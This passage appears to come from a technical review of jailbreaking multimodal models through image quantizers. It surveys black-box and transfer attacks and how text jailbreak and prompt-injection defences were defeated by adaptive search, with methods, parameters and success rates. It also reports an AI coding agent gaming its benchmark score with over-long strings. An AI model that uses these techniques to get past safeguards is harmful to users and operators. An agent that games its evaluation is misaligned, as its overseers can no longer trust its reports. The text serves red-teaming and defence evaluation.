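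The attacker could deal with this by checking candidates during the search. Some text attacks already discard strings that the tokenizer would split differently. An image attacker could similarly decode each candidate, encode it again and score the resulting codes, so that every candidate corresponds to a real picture. The check would take little compute, because image tokenizers are much smaller than the language models that process their output. Q-MLLM has no decoder, so the attacker would have to train one or fit the pixels separately.

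The speech results give some reason to expect this to work, but images could be harder. A speech attacker can add as many units as the model accepts after a question, while a Q-MLLM image always has 576 positions. Q-MLLM also has about 16 times as many codes as SpeechGPT has units, so its cells may be smaller and harder to hit. However, the attacker can use any picture, at least against their own chatbot.

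## Black-box search over pixels

An attacker can treat the image tokenizer and language model together as one unknown function that takes pixels and returns a score, such as the log-probability of a compliant opening. The search doesn't use gradients, so the quantizer's zero derivative doesn't matter. Every candidate is a real image, so the search also avoids code sequences that no image can produce. The drawback is that it needs many queries.

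### Estimating a slope where the gradient is zero

Let $f(v)$ be the score for image $v$. Its blurred version $f_\sigma(v)$ is the average score of many noisy copies $v + \sigma u$, where $u$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The blurred function has a gradient even if $f$ has none:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(v+\sigma u)\,u}{\sigma}\right].$$

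The right-hand side contains no derivative of $f$ because, when we write the average as an integral, $v$ appears only in the smooth bell curve that describes the noise. The attacker estimates the gradient by querying the model on noisy copies and averaging.

Take the earlier example with one pixel, an encoder $h = 10v$ and codes at 0 and 1. Let the score be 0 for code 0 and 1 for code 1, so the score jumps at $v = 0.05$. At $v = 0.03$ the true gradient is zero. A probe with $\sigma = 0.02$ and $u = 1.5$ lands at 0.06, scores 1 and contributes $1.5/0.02 = 75$ to the average. A probe with $u = -0.5$ scores 0 and contributes nothing. The exact averages are:

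| $\sigma$ | Probes that cross the border | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | practically none | practically 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.003% | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| 0.02 | 15.9% | 12.1 |
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 3.9 |

The slope is positive, so an attacker who follows it will correctly raise the pixel. It is steepest when $\sigma$ equals the distance to the border. With $\sigma = 0.005$, an attacker who sends 100 probes has a 99.7% chance of getting only zeros.

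In practice, attackers send probes in pairs, $v + \sigma u$ and $v - \sigma u$, and multiply $u$ by the difference in score divided by $2\sigma$. This estimate has the same average as one from single probes, but it cancels whatever the two scores have in common, which would otherwise add noise.

Even small probes change some of a real image's codes. For example, random noise of about 1/255 changed 28% of MedITok's codes. A quantized model's score therefore probably changes in many small steps rather than one large jump, and blurring the score works well when the steps are small.

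### What each method queries and accepts

SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) dates from 1992. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue et al., 2018) used it to attack image classifiers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) did the same with natural evolution strategies, a nearly identical method that draws its noise from a different distribution. Unlike these two methods, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) doesn't estimate a gradient.

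| Method | What it queries | What it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Pairs of images in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, at random | Every step along the averaged estimate, even if the score gets worse |
| Natural evolution strategies | Pairs of images with opposite Gaussian noise | Every step along the sign of the averaged estimate |
| Square Attack | One image in which a random square has a new colour shift | Only a change that improves the score |

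Square Attack changes a square region of the image at each step, moving each colour channel in it to the upper or lower limit of the perturbation budget. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. Because each change is as large as the budget allows, rounding is less likely to erase it than a smaller change. The method also has no $\sigma$ to tune. But it relies only on comparing candidates' scores, so it makes no progress while every candidate gets the same score.

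The shape of the change strongly affects how many queries an attack needs. On an ordinary ImageNet classifier with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), successful attacks took an average of 73 queries with squares, 339 when the same number of pixels were scattered over the image, and 401 when each scattered pixel also changed in its own random direction. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this to the design of convolutional networks, whose filters each cover a small square window and respond most when a change fills it. Image tokenizers that process square patches might be similarly sensitive, but that is a guess.

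### How the cost grows with the number of pixels

A random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given gradient. If the score is roughly linear near the current image, an estimate from $n$ pairs of probes makes an angle with the true gradient whose cosine is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n+d}} .$$

A 224 by 224 RGB image has $d = 150{,}528$ input dimensions. At that size, one pair of queries gives a gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.0026 to the true gradient. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes about 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 queries, for a single step. An attacker who can compute the true gradient gets a cosine of 1 from one forward and one backward pass. The search can still make progress with poor estimates, because many slightly useful steps add up.

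Uesato and colleagues tested how the number of samples per step affects SPSA. They ran it for up to 300 steps against an ImageNet classifier, with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The classifier's accuracy fell to 29% with 256 samples per step, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. Natural evolution strategies gave nearly the same results. On CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 values, SPSA needed just 2,048 model evaluations in total to push accuracy below 5%.

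Updating one patch at a time makes each estimate more accurate. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so about 1,000 pairs give a cosine of 0.5. But the image has 49 such patches, and estimating all of them that well takes the same 100,000 queries as before. The attacker does benefit from changing the image after each patch and using the improved image for the next. To reduce the total number of queries, the attacker has to search over fewer numbers, as Square Attack does by shifting all the pixels in a square together.

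### Masked gradients in 2018

Gradient-free search proved useful against defences that relied on gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues define "obscurity" as the difference between a model's true worst-case error and the error a particular attack finds.

One of their targets was a defence that compresses each image with JPEG before classifying it. JPEG rounds the strengths of wave patterns in small blocks, so this defence is a quantizer. Its designers had tested it with images optimized against the undefended classifier. In a replication of that test at 2/255, the defended model kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet. SPSA queried the compression and the classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

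The other defence was PixelDefend, which moves each image toward what a generative model considers likely. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 75% to 10%. The test covered only 100 images because both the defence and the search are slow, and a longer search might have lowered the accuracy further.

The same method can show that a model's gradients are probably reliable. A classifier trained on attacked images kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under the ordinary gradient attack. SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack failed on only 0.2% of images.

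Andriushchenko and colleagues later used Square Attack to show that gradients can be unreliable. They tested a digit classifier whose defence penalizes confident outputs. One run of a gradient attack reduced its accuracy to 70.6% and 10,000 restarts reduced it to 5.0%, but one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.6%. They also cite an earlier genetic algorithm that reduced the accuracy of defences based on discretization.

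Zhao and colleagues could not rule out that Square Attack would work against Q-MLLM. The attack's success against classifiers is a good reason to try it, but doesn't prove that a jailbreak image exists.

### Jailbreak images found by queries alone

At least two papers have used these estimates to jailbreak multimodal models. *Zer0-Jack* (Chen, Wang and Wei, 2024) optimizes a separate image for each request, one 32-by-32 patch at a time, with a single pair of probes per patch. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, 2026) looks for one image that works with many requests. Its method, ZO-SPSA, changes all the pixels at once.

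| | Zer0-Jack | ZO-SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 55 iterations on average, no total given | 50,000 forward passes |
| Feedback needed | Log-probabilities of a short compliant opening | Probabilities of harmful target text |
| Highest success rate | 98.2% (MiniGPT-4) | 83% (InstructBLIP) |
| Does the victim quantize images? | No for the three open models, unknown for GPT-4o | No |

For Zer0-Jack, 55 iterations take about 5,400 queries if each iteration is one pass over all 49 patches, or 110 if each covers a single patch.

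The 98.2% comes from 168 requests in a version of MM-SafetyBench, and MiniGPT-4 already complied with 44.0% of those when given a plain black image. LLaVA-1.5 is a better test because it complied with none of 100 requests from a different set when the image was black. After the search, it complied with 90%. A gradient attack with full access to the weights reached 91%, so the lack of gradients barely reduced the attacker's success on this model.

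Guan and colleagues tested their single image on 100 new requests, with success rates of 83% on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. The white-box attack they compare against needed 5,000 iterations. As their algorithm is written, each step draws one random pattern and moves every pixel either along it or against it, which is a crude way to search so many dimensions. The loss fluctuated without steadily declining. Finding each image took 10 to 30 hours on one GPU.

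All the open models in both studies take continuous image features, so the success rates don't show how well the attacks work on models that quantize images into discrete codes. Outsiders can't check whether GPT-4o does this.

Zer0-Jack does contain one result that bears on rounding. Chen and colleagues varied the size of the probe, which corresponds to $\sigma$, against MiniGPT-4:

| Probe size | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
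|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 43% | 72% | 95% | 62% | 11% |

The model complied with 11% of these requests without any attack, so the smallest probes achieved nothing. MiniGPT-4 has no codebook that could explain this failure, so numerical rounding probably erased the tiny score differences these probes produced. Guan and colleagues also found that too small a probe weakens the attack.

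The noise scale $\sigma$ that works best on a continuous model is probably too small for a quantized one. ZO-SPSA adds noise of about 0.0001 to each pixel value. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is roughly a fortieth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. Scaling down the MedITok measurement suggests that this noise would change about 1% of the codes, or six of the 576 in a Q-MLLM image. Each comparison would then depend on only a few codes, so the gradient estimate would be very noisy. An attacker who used the published $\sigma$ might conclude that the codebook stops the attack, when a larger $\sigma$ would have succeeded.

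Testing this would take little compute. Under Q-MLLM's threat model, the attacker has the weights and so can compute every probability. Guan and colleagues attacked models somewhat larger than Q-MLLM-7B, so a search of the same length should take about a day on one GPU, plus the time to try several values of $\sigma$.

### Jailbreak images made on another model

An attacker can also optimize an image on an open model and then send it to a closed one. This method needs very few queries to the closed model, but the image has to work on a model it was not optimized on.

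*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between models, using more than 40 open models. Gradient search always jailbroke the model it targeted, usually within 500 steps. The resulting images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the same vision encoder or language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no other models.

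Images transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one was trained on additional data, an image optimized on one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original target. Training the same model for longer made the image steadily less effective. A target whose connector between encoder and language model was first trained separately was immune, even to an image optimized on eight closely related models. Such an image raised the other targets' scores nearly to the maximum.

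Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the optimizer too much freedom. A 20-token text suffix has at most about $10^{100}$ possible values, while a 512-by-512 image has about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$, so the search can easily find a solution that exploits one model's peculiarities. If they are right, a codebook might help the attacker by leaving much less room for such solutions, since Q-MLLM's codes allow at most about $10^{2{,}420}$ sequences. This could help only between models that share an image tokenizer, because another tokenizer would assign different codes to the same picture. The Chameleon evidence doesn't support this idea, since images optimized on the smaller version failed on the larger one.

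Newer work tries to restrict that freedom. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies random transformations during the search and penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so that the image depends less on details only one model responds to. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) adds to the objective a term that approximates how models in general tend to refuse or produce harmful text. It reports that images made this way on an open model got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

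Both black-box studies also report transfer, but their results are weaker than they look. Images that Chen and colleagues optimized on MiniGPT-4 had a 51.8% success rate on GPT-4o (an appendix labels the model GPT-4o-mini), compared with 40.5% for the original images. Of the 87 successes, 66 were in political lobbying, legal opinions, financial advice, health advice and government decisions, where a helpful answer is often harmless. None of the 15 requests about illegal activity or malware succeeded.

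In tests by Guan and colleagues, LLaVA gave toxic continuations to 9.2% of provocative text snippets when shown a clean image, and to between 61.4% and 61.6% when shown an optimized one, regardless of which of the three models the image was made for. An image made for LLaVA should normally work better on LLaVA than one made for another model. The similar rates suggest that part of the effect comes from altering the image at all, rather than from the optimization, and a comparison with clean images can't rule this out.

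Attacks that make a model misidentify an image's content transfer much more reliably than jailbreak images do. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, altered photographs so that five open vision encoders would represent them like a chosen target picture. With no pixel changed by more than 16/255, closed models described the target picture instead of the original in 60.8% of cases for GPT-5.4, 70.2% for Gemini 3.1 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7. The difference may arise because different encoders learn similar representations of a dog or a car, while a jailbreak image exploits how one particular language model reacts to its encoder's output. That would make imitating a picture that already jailbreaks the target model more promising than transferring an optimized pattern. Nearly all of these transfer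 results concern models with continuous features or closed models whose design is secret.

### Hidden probabilities, query limits and noisy replies

Companies that run closed models have defences against query-based search that work whether or not the model quantizes its images. The most effective is to hide the probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues measured what this costs an attacker who wants an ImageNet classifier to give a chosen wrong label, with a budget of 0.05:

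| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker sees only labels, the classifier's output is a step function, much like a quantizer's. Ilyas and colleagues again smoothed it, this time by adding random noise to the image many times and using the share of noisy copies that kept the target label as a score. This works because the attack starts from a picture of the target class and gradually makes it resemble the original photograph.

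Someone attacking a chatbot usually has no such starting point. If the model refuses every noisy copy, the score is zero everywhere and gives no direction. If the attacker already has a working jailbreak image, this method can only disguise it. Randomness in the model's replies helps a little, because the attacker can send the same image repeatedly and count how often the model complies. But distinguishing a 1% compliance rate from a 2% rate takes roughly 2,300 replies per image by the usual statistical standards, while a reported log-probability could show the difference in one query.

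Companies often expose some of a model's token probabilities. OpenAI's interface reported only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and a compliant opening may not be among them. Chen and colleagues therefore used a setting that lets users favour particular tokens to force GPT-4o to write each word of the opening, and read off its log-probability. The attack succeeded on 69% of requests when combined with the handwritten template that Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion had used on text models, compared with 30% for the template alone. Chen and colleagues note that the attack can't work through the web version of a chatbot or on interfaces that return no probabilities.

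Price alone is a weak limit, since that attack cost about 80 cents per request. Query limits would hinder a search for one universal image more, because such a search takes tens of thousands of queries. A company could also look for accounts that send long runs of nearly identical pictures. Chen and colleagues argue that such detection would miss their attack because the images from different iterations lie far apart in an encoder's feature space. However, the two probes in each pair differ only by a tiny perturbation, so a detector that compares consecutive queries might still notice them.

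Noise in the reported scores makes small probes unreliable. The two-point estimate divides any error by $2\sigma$, so an error of 0.01 becomes 50 when $\sigma$ is 0.0001 but only 0.5 when $\sigma$ is 0.01. The attacker can average repeated queries, but halving the error takes four times as many. A larger $\sigma$ needs fewer queries but blurs the finer detail of the score. If the model also quantizes its images, the attacker would probably need a larger $\sigma$ anyway.

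## What happened to text defences that relied on hard search

Text is the only kind of input for which a discrete barrier has faced years of organized attack. The tokenizer was the first such barrier, and from 2023 researchers made the attacker's search harder still by adding filters, rewriting steps and special training. The record of these text defences is the closest available guide to how long an image quantizer might resist attack.

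### The view in mid-2023

In June 2023, searching over text looked nearly hopeless, and much harder than searching over images. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to make chat models output a chosen toxic phrase. Using 30 tokens, ARCA, the better of two text methods, succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna. Gradient search over pixels succeeded every time against four multimodal models with continuous image features, in at most 500 steps.

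Either Vicuna was robust to adversarial text or the text methods were too weak to tell. To find out which, the team tested the same methods on problems known to have solutions. They put up to a million short token sequences in front of a passage, ran the older model GPT-2 on each, and noted next words that came up only about once in a million. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced such a word. Of the two methods, ARCA passed 11% of these tests and GBDA passed 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA still passed only 31%. Both methods failed most of the tests even though solutions existed, so their failure on Vicuna was little evidence that it was robust.

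A similar check would work on Q-MLLM. FigStep succeeded on a few requests, so for each of those an image that jailbreaks the model exists. If ImgJP failed on the same requests with the same accompanying text, its search would have missed an image that works. Zhao and colleagues do not report such a test.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would jailbreak aligned models. Their image attacks had shown that some input vectors make a language model misbehave, but not that any sequence of real tokens does the same. About a month later, Zou and colleagues published greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which jailbroke Vicuna on nearly all requests.

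### A bet on expensive search

GCG worked, but it was slow. In September 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimated in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that it required five to six orders of magnitude more computation than an attack on an image model. They reasoned that simple defences that had failed for images might work for text, because making the search even harder could make the attack impractical.

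One of their defences was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\mathrm{ppl}(x) = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Bigr).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. GCG strings are gibberish and have far higher perplexity than ordinary prompts, so a filter with a fixed threshold catches them easily. The table gives GCG's success rate with and without each defence. The first three rows are for Vicuna and the last is for a model trained on the Alpaca instruction data.

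| Defence | GCG success | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter on stretches of 10 tokens | 79% → 0% | rejects 9% of harmless prompts, averaged over five models |
| Paraphrasing each prompt with ChatGPT | 79% → 5% | answer quality about 10% lower |
| Retokenization (splitting words into unusual pieces) | 79% → 52% | quality score 54.4 → 47.6 |
| Training on handwritten harmful prompts | 96% → 95% | quality score 48.5 → 47.4 |

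Jain and colleagues then tried attacks designed to get past the defences. Against the perplexity filter, they added a penalty for improbable text to GCG's objective, but GCG could not satisfy both goals. When the penalty was large, the attack did worse than sending the bare request. The best compromise used shorter strings. The filter let 32% of them through, and the attack succeeded 52% of the time when no filter was in place.

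Paraphrasing looked easier to beat. Using the paraphrasing model's weights, the team found a prompt that made it return a chosen ten-token gibberish string exactly, though they showed this for only one string. Their adaptive attack on retokenization did no better than ordinary GCG on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco. Adversarial training did badly partly because the team trained on handwritten prompts instead of GCG strings, each of which can take hours to find.

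They wrote that the weakness of text optimizers "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not."

### The perplexity filter a year later

The situation changed within about a year, at least for perplexity filters. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter from counts of neighbouring tokens in a trillion tokens of text and set it to accept 99.9% of ordinary text. It caught nearly all strings from unmodified GCG and from the random search by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion. The team then restricted both attacks to replacements that pass the filter. Each arrow in the table runs from the original attack without the filter to the adapted attack with it.

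| Model | GCG | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36% → 24% | 82% → 63% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28% → 19% | 96% → 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% → 8% | 95% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% → 7% | 97% → 96% |
| Gemma-7B | 14% → 14% | 46% → 45% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70% → 60% | 98% → 95% |
| Average of ten models | 28% → 24% | 89% → 82% |

(The figures for random search include the help of its handwritten template.)

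On Llama-2-7B, the team also tested a filter like the one Jain and colleagues had used, which computes perplexity with a language model. Random search succeeded on 62% of 50 requests, down from 90% without a filter, and the median attack took about seven times as much computation. A GPU that performs $10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 40 minutes for it instead of 6.

Jain and colleagues count such extra computation as protection. Boreiko and colleagues call it a false sense of robustness, because attackers willing to spend the computation can still find the jailbreaks. The second view fits better here, since 40 minutes would deter hardly anyone, though a thousandfold increase would deter more attackers.

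The filter still gave some protection. With a stricter threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary text, random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. But rejecting the other 5% would annoy users, and even the lenient version rejected 26% of requests in Spanish and 69% in Finnish.

### Defences without a gradient

Some text defences block gradients much as an image quantizer does. *SmoothLLM* (2023) describes one that makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the model's answers by vote. It cut GCG's success rate below 1%. Because the random changes and the vote have no useful derivative, its designers built a differentiable substitute and attacked that. The resulting strings were no stronger than ordinary attack strings, which could mean that the defence is sound or that the substitute was poor. PAIR, which needs no gradient, still succeeded half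 as often as before on Vicuna and GPT-4.

Developers still use the missing gradient as a reason for lighter testing. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports adaptive tests only with PAIR because, it argues, only black-box attacks can be adapted to a non-differentiable defence. But PAIR is a weak choice. In tests by Boreiko and colleagues, it succeeded on 4% of requests to Llama-2-7B, while random search, which also needs no gradient, succeeded on 82%.

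Developers can miss a weakness in their own defence even when they test it with an adaptive attack. JBShield detects jailbreaks from patterns in the model's internal activity, and its developers had measured a 0% success rate for a version of GCG that they modified to evade it. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) kept GCG as the search algorithm and changed only the objective. They tried several objectives, and the simpler ones did not beat the detector consistently. Their final attack on Llama-3-8B had an average success rate of 46.2% across five configurations, and reached up to 30.7% against the full defence, which also intervenes in the model's processing.

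They also propose a replacement that checks many layers of the model at once. Their best attack on it, which used full knowledge of the design, succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. This is better evidence than a test with unmodified GCG, but the figure comes from the defence's own designers, as JBShield's 0% did.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

The broadest test came in October 2025, when a team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Two were designed to stop jailbreaks and the other ten to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that another person's assistant will read.

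| Type of defence | Defence | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% for both |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter models | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90% or more |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
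| | Data Sentinel | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

For each defence, the team chose the attack they thought most likely to work, which was rarely a gradient attack. They ran GCG only against RPO, where it reached 96%, and they call current gradient methods for text unreliable. The other results in the table come either from a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write better attacks or from an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts after seeing how the target responded.

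People did even better than the evolutionary search. The team ran a contest with more than 500 participants, which shared 29 scenarios with the search. In each of these, at least one participant succeeded, whereas the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each. Comparing many people with one run of the search favors the people, but the best individual who attempted all 29 scenarios still succeeded in 75%.

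The discreteness of text mattered less and less because the strongest attackers stopped swapping single tokens, as GCG does. Instead, a language model or a person writes whole sentences, such as an official-looking note that presents the malicious action as a required step. Such sentences exploit the target model's understanding of text.

Circuit Breakers held the success rate of nearly every image attack on Chameleon to zero, but on text, the reinforcement learning attack beat it every time. This suggests that the Chameleon figures reflect the limits of the attacks at least as much as the strength of the defence.

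The evolutionary search did not always succeed. Without any added defence, it worked 75% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and 100% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Spotlighting lowered the success rate against GPT-5 Mini to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these numbers, but they did not try one. PIGuard stopped more attacks than the other filters, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

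The 12 defences are not a random sample, because the team deliberately left out designs in which the assistant settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Attacks on those designs would fail in most of the test scenarios, because the text cannot influence which actions the assistant takes. Such designs limit what an assistant can do, but their protection does not depend on the attacker failing to find the right words.

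### Agents that design the search

Adaptive attacks used to require an expert's time for each new defence. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents did part of this work. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with 33 published attacks and their scores. In each of about 100 rounds, it proposed a new search algorithm, tested it within a fixed computing budget and used the result to plan the next one.

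One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 requests the agent had not seen, the best existing algorithm got 47.5% past the screen and the agent's best got 80%. In a second experiment, the agent developed algorithms to force three unrelated 7-billion-parameter models to output random tokens. One of these algorithms then hijacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning.

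The agents mostly recombined and tuned known methods. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game its score, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. The gains vanished on new requests. All the algorithms need the target's gradients, so they do not help against a model whose weights are secret.

A published defence that has withstood every existing algorithm at its default settings may still fall to a combination of known techniques that an agent finds in a few days. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated attack as the minimum test for any new defence. The finding is consistent with Ben-Tov and Sharif's complaint that standard safety benchmarks have not adopted attack techniques already known to work.

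The benefit may come more slowly for image quantizers, because the literature on jailbreaking through image codes is tiny and an agent would have little to recombine. When Claude started with GCG alone instead of the full library, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12 (lower is better for the attacker). But the literature on gradient attacks against image classifiers is very large, and much of it should apply to pixels fed into a quantizer.

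### Where text held up better

Strings optimized on one model often fail on others. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports tests on 13 open models of GCG strings optimized on groups of models that had earlier produced transferable attacks. On average, the strings did not change the rate of harmful answers from Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Strings did not even transfer reliably between the two sizes of Llama-2. Companies that keep their weights secret therefore have real protection against this kind of attack.

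Meade and colleagues also found that models trained on human preferences resisted direct GCG attacks. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the resulting strings raised the rate of harmful answers by only 4 percentage points. Meade and colleagues noted that better strings might exist, and six months later Boreiko and colleagues reported a 96% attack success rate on that model using random search and a template.

The same pattern explains most of the weak results on newer models. GCG succeeded on 9% of requests to Llama-3-8B and 10% to Llama-3.1-8B, but random search succeeded on 95% and 97% in the same table, so the low GCG rates are not good evidence of progress over Llama-2. GPT-5 Mini is a better example of progress, because it resisted the evolutionary search and people too. In the contest, between 0.2% and 1.4% of submissions against it succeeded, compared with up to 43.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nobody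 outside OpenAI can tell how much of this resistance comes from training and how much from other safeguards.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defence that compares each prompt with a collection of known jailbreaks, among other checks. Its developers replaced words with synonyms in 1,440 jailbreak prompts, for up to 20 rounds each, to make them resemble the collection less. Only 16% got past the similarity check, and 1.4% of the 1,440 ended in a jailbreak, compared with 4.9% of the originals. This is weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the rewording aimed only to lower the similarity score and may have damaged the parts that made the prompts effective. An attacker who tested each new version on the model would keep the ones that still worked.

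### How far the comparison carries over to images

Of the differences between image and text inputs, the encoder helps image attackers most, because it lets them move hundreds of vectors toward new codes at once if they have a usable substitute for the quantizer's gradient. On Chameleon, this made image attacks take less compute than text attacks. A substitute gradient can still work poorly. In *Claudini*, one of the agent's text algorithms used a straight-through gradient and ended with a loss of 11.9, about 100 times that of the best algorithm, though the agent did not tune the straight-through algorithm.

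The larger number of symbols helps only some attackers. Jain and colleagues point out that a longer string gives a discrete search a larger space to cover with the same number of trials, so the search may do no better. Extra freedom doesn't hinder an attacker who optimizes continuous inputs. The 576 positions in a Q-MLLM image therefore clearly help an attacker who follows gradients over pixels, but an attacker who swaps codes gets more options along with a larger space to search.

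Images also get past the perplexity filter, which was one of the more useful text defences. Users expect prompts to read as language, but they upload screenshots, diagrams and blurry photographs, so an ordinary image is harder to define. Chameleon's own probabilities could not separate jailbreak images from harmless ones. An attacker who plants an image for someone else to open has less freedom, because the image must look innocent.

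One difference that favours the defender is that some harmful code sequences may not correspond to any picture. This is a serious obstacle for attackers who search over codes first, but it matters much less for those who optimize pixels throughout.

The other advantage is that no language model can write in image codes the way it writes English, so the attacks that did best in the tests by Nasr and colleagues have no direct counterpart. The nearest equivalent would be a program that composes pictures containing text or recognizable objects and revises them based on the model's responses. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench use pictures of this kind without revising them, and about 3.5% of their pictures got past Q-MLLM. Results from text attacks suggest that such rates can rise steeply once the attacker adapts. Against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, a fixed attack template never succeeded, while the evolutionary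 search succeeded in 75% of cases. However, rounding blurs text in pictures, so this kind of search might be less effective against Q-MLLM.

Training could also work better as a defence for images than for text. Nasr and colleagues note that the only training that has given meaningful robustness in computer vision optimizes fresh attacks at every step. This took too much compute for Jain and colleagues to do with text. Image attacks take little enough compute to make it feasible, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed by retraining tokenizers.

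An attacker who controls the conversation can use text instead of an image. The language model behind a quantizer still accepts text, so every text attack described here applies to it. Against that attacker, even a perfect quantizer would only make images no more dangerous than text. A quantizer could do more against images planted by an attacker who has no access to the text box.

The text record suggests that skilled attackers who have Q-MLLM's weights and adapt their search to its quantizer will probably succeed on far more than the zero out of 520 requests that ImgJP managed. ARCA on Vicuna, GCG against perplexity filters and the first adaptive attack on JBShield all produced reassuring results, but changing the search or its objective overturned each of them. The 47.5% on Chameleon also supports this forecast, and it comes from an actual image quantizer.

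The record is much less useful for predicting how high the success rate would go. Adaptive attacks on text defences have reached success rates from a few per cent to 100%. Some of the lowest figures come from the defences' own designers, who may have missed better attacks. But people also publish successful attacks more readily than failed ones, so the record may make defences look weaker than they are. The record is even less useful for predicting when an attack would succeed. The gap between a reassuring result and a successful attack was about three months for MetaSecAlign and 13 months for perplexity filters, but these gaps mostly reflect how soon somebody competent tried. Q-MLLM's ten months without a published attack are therefore weak evidence of its strength.
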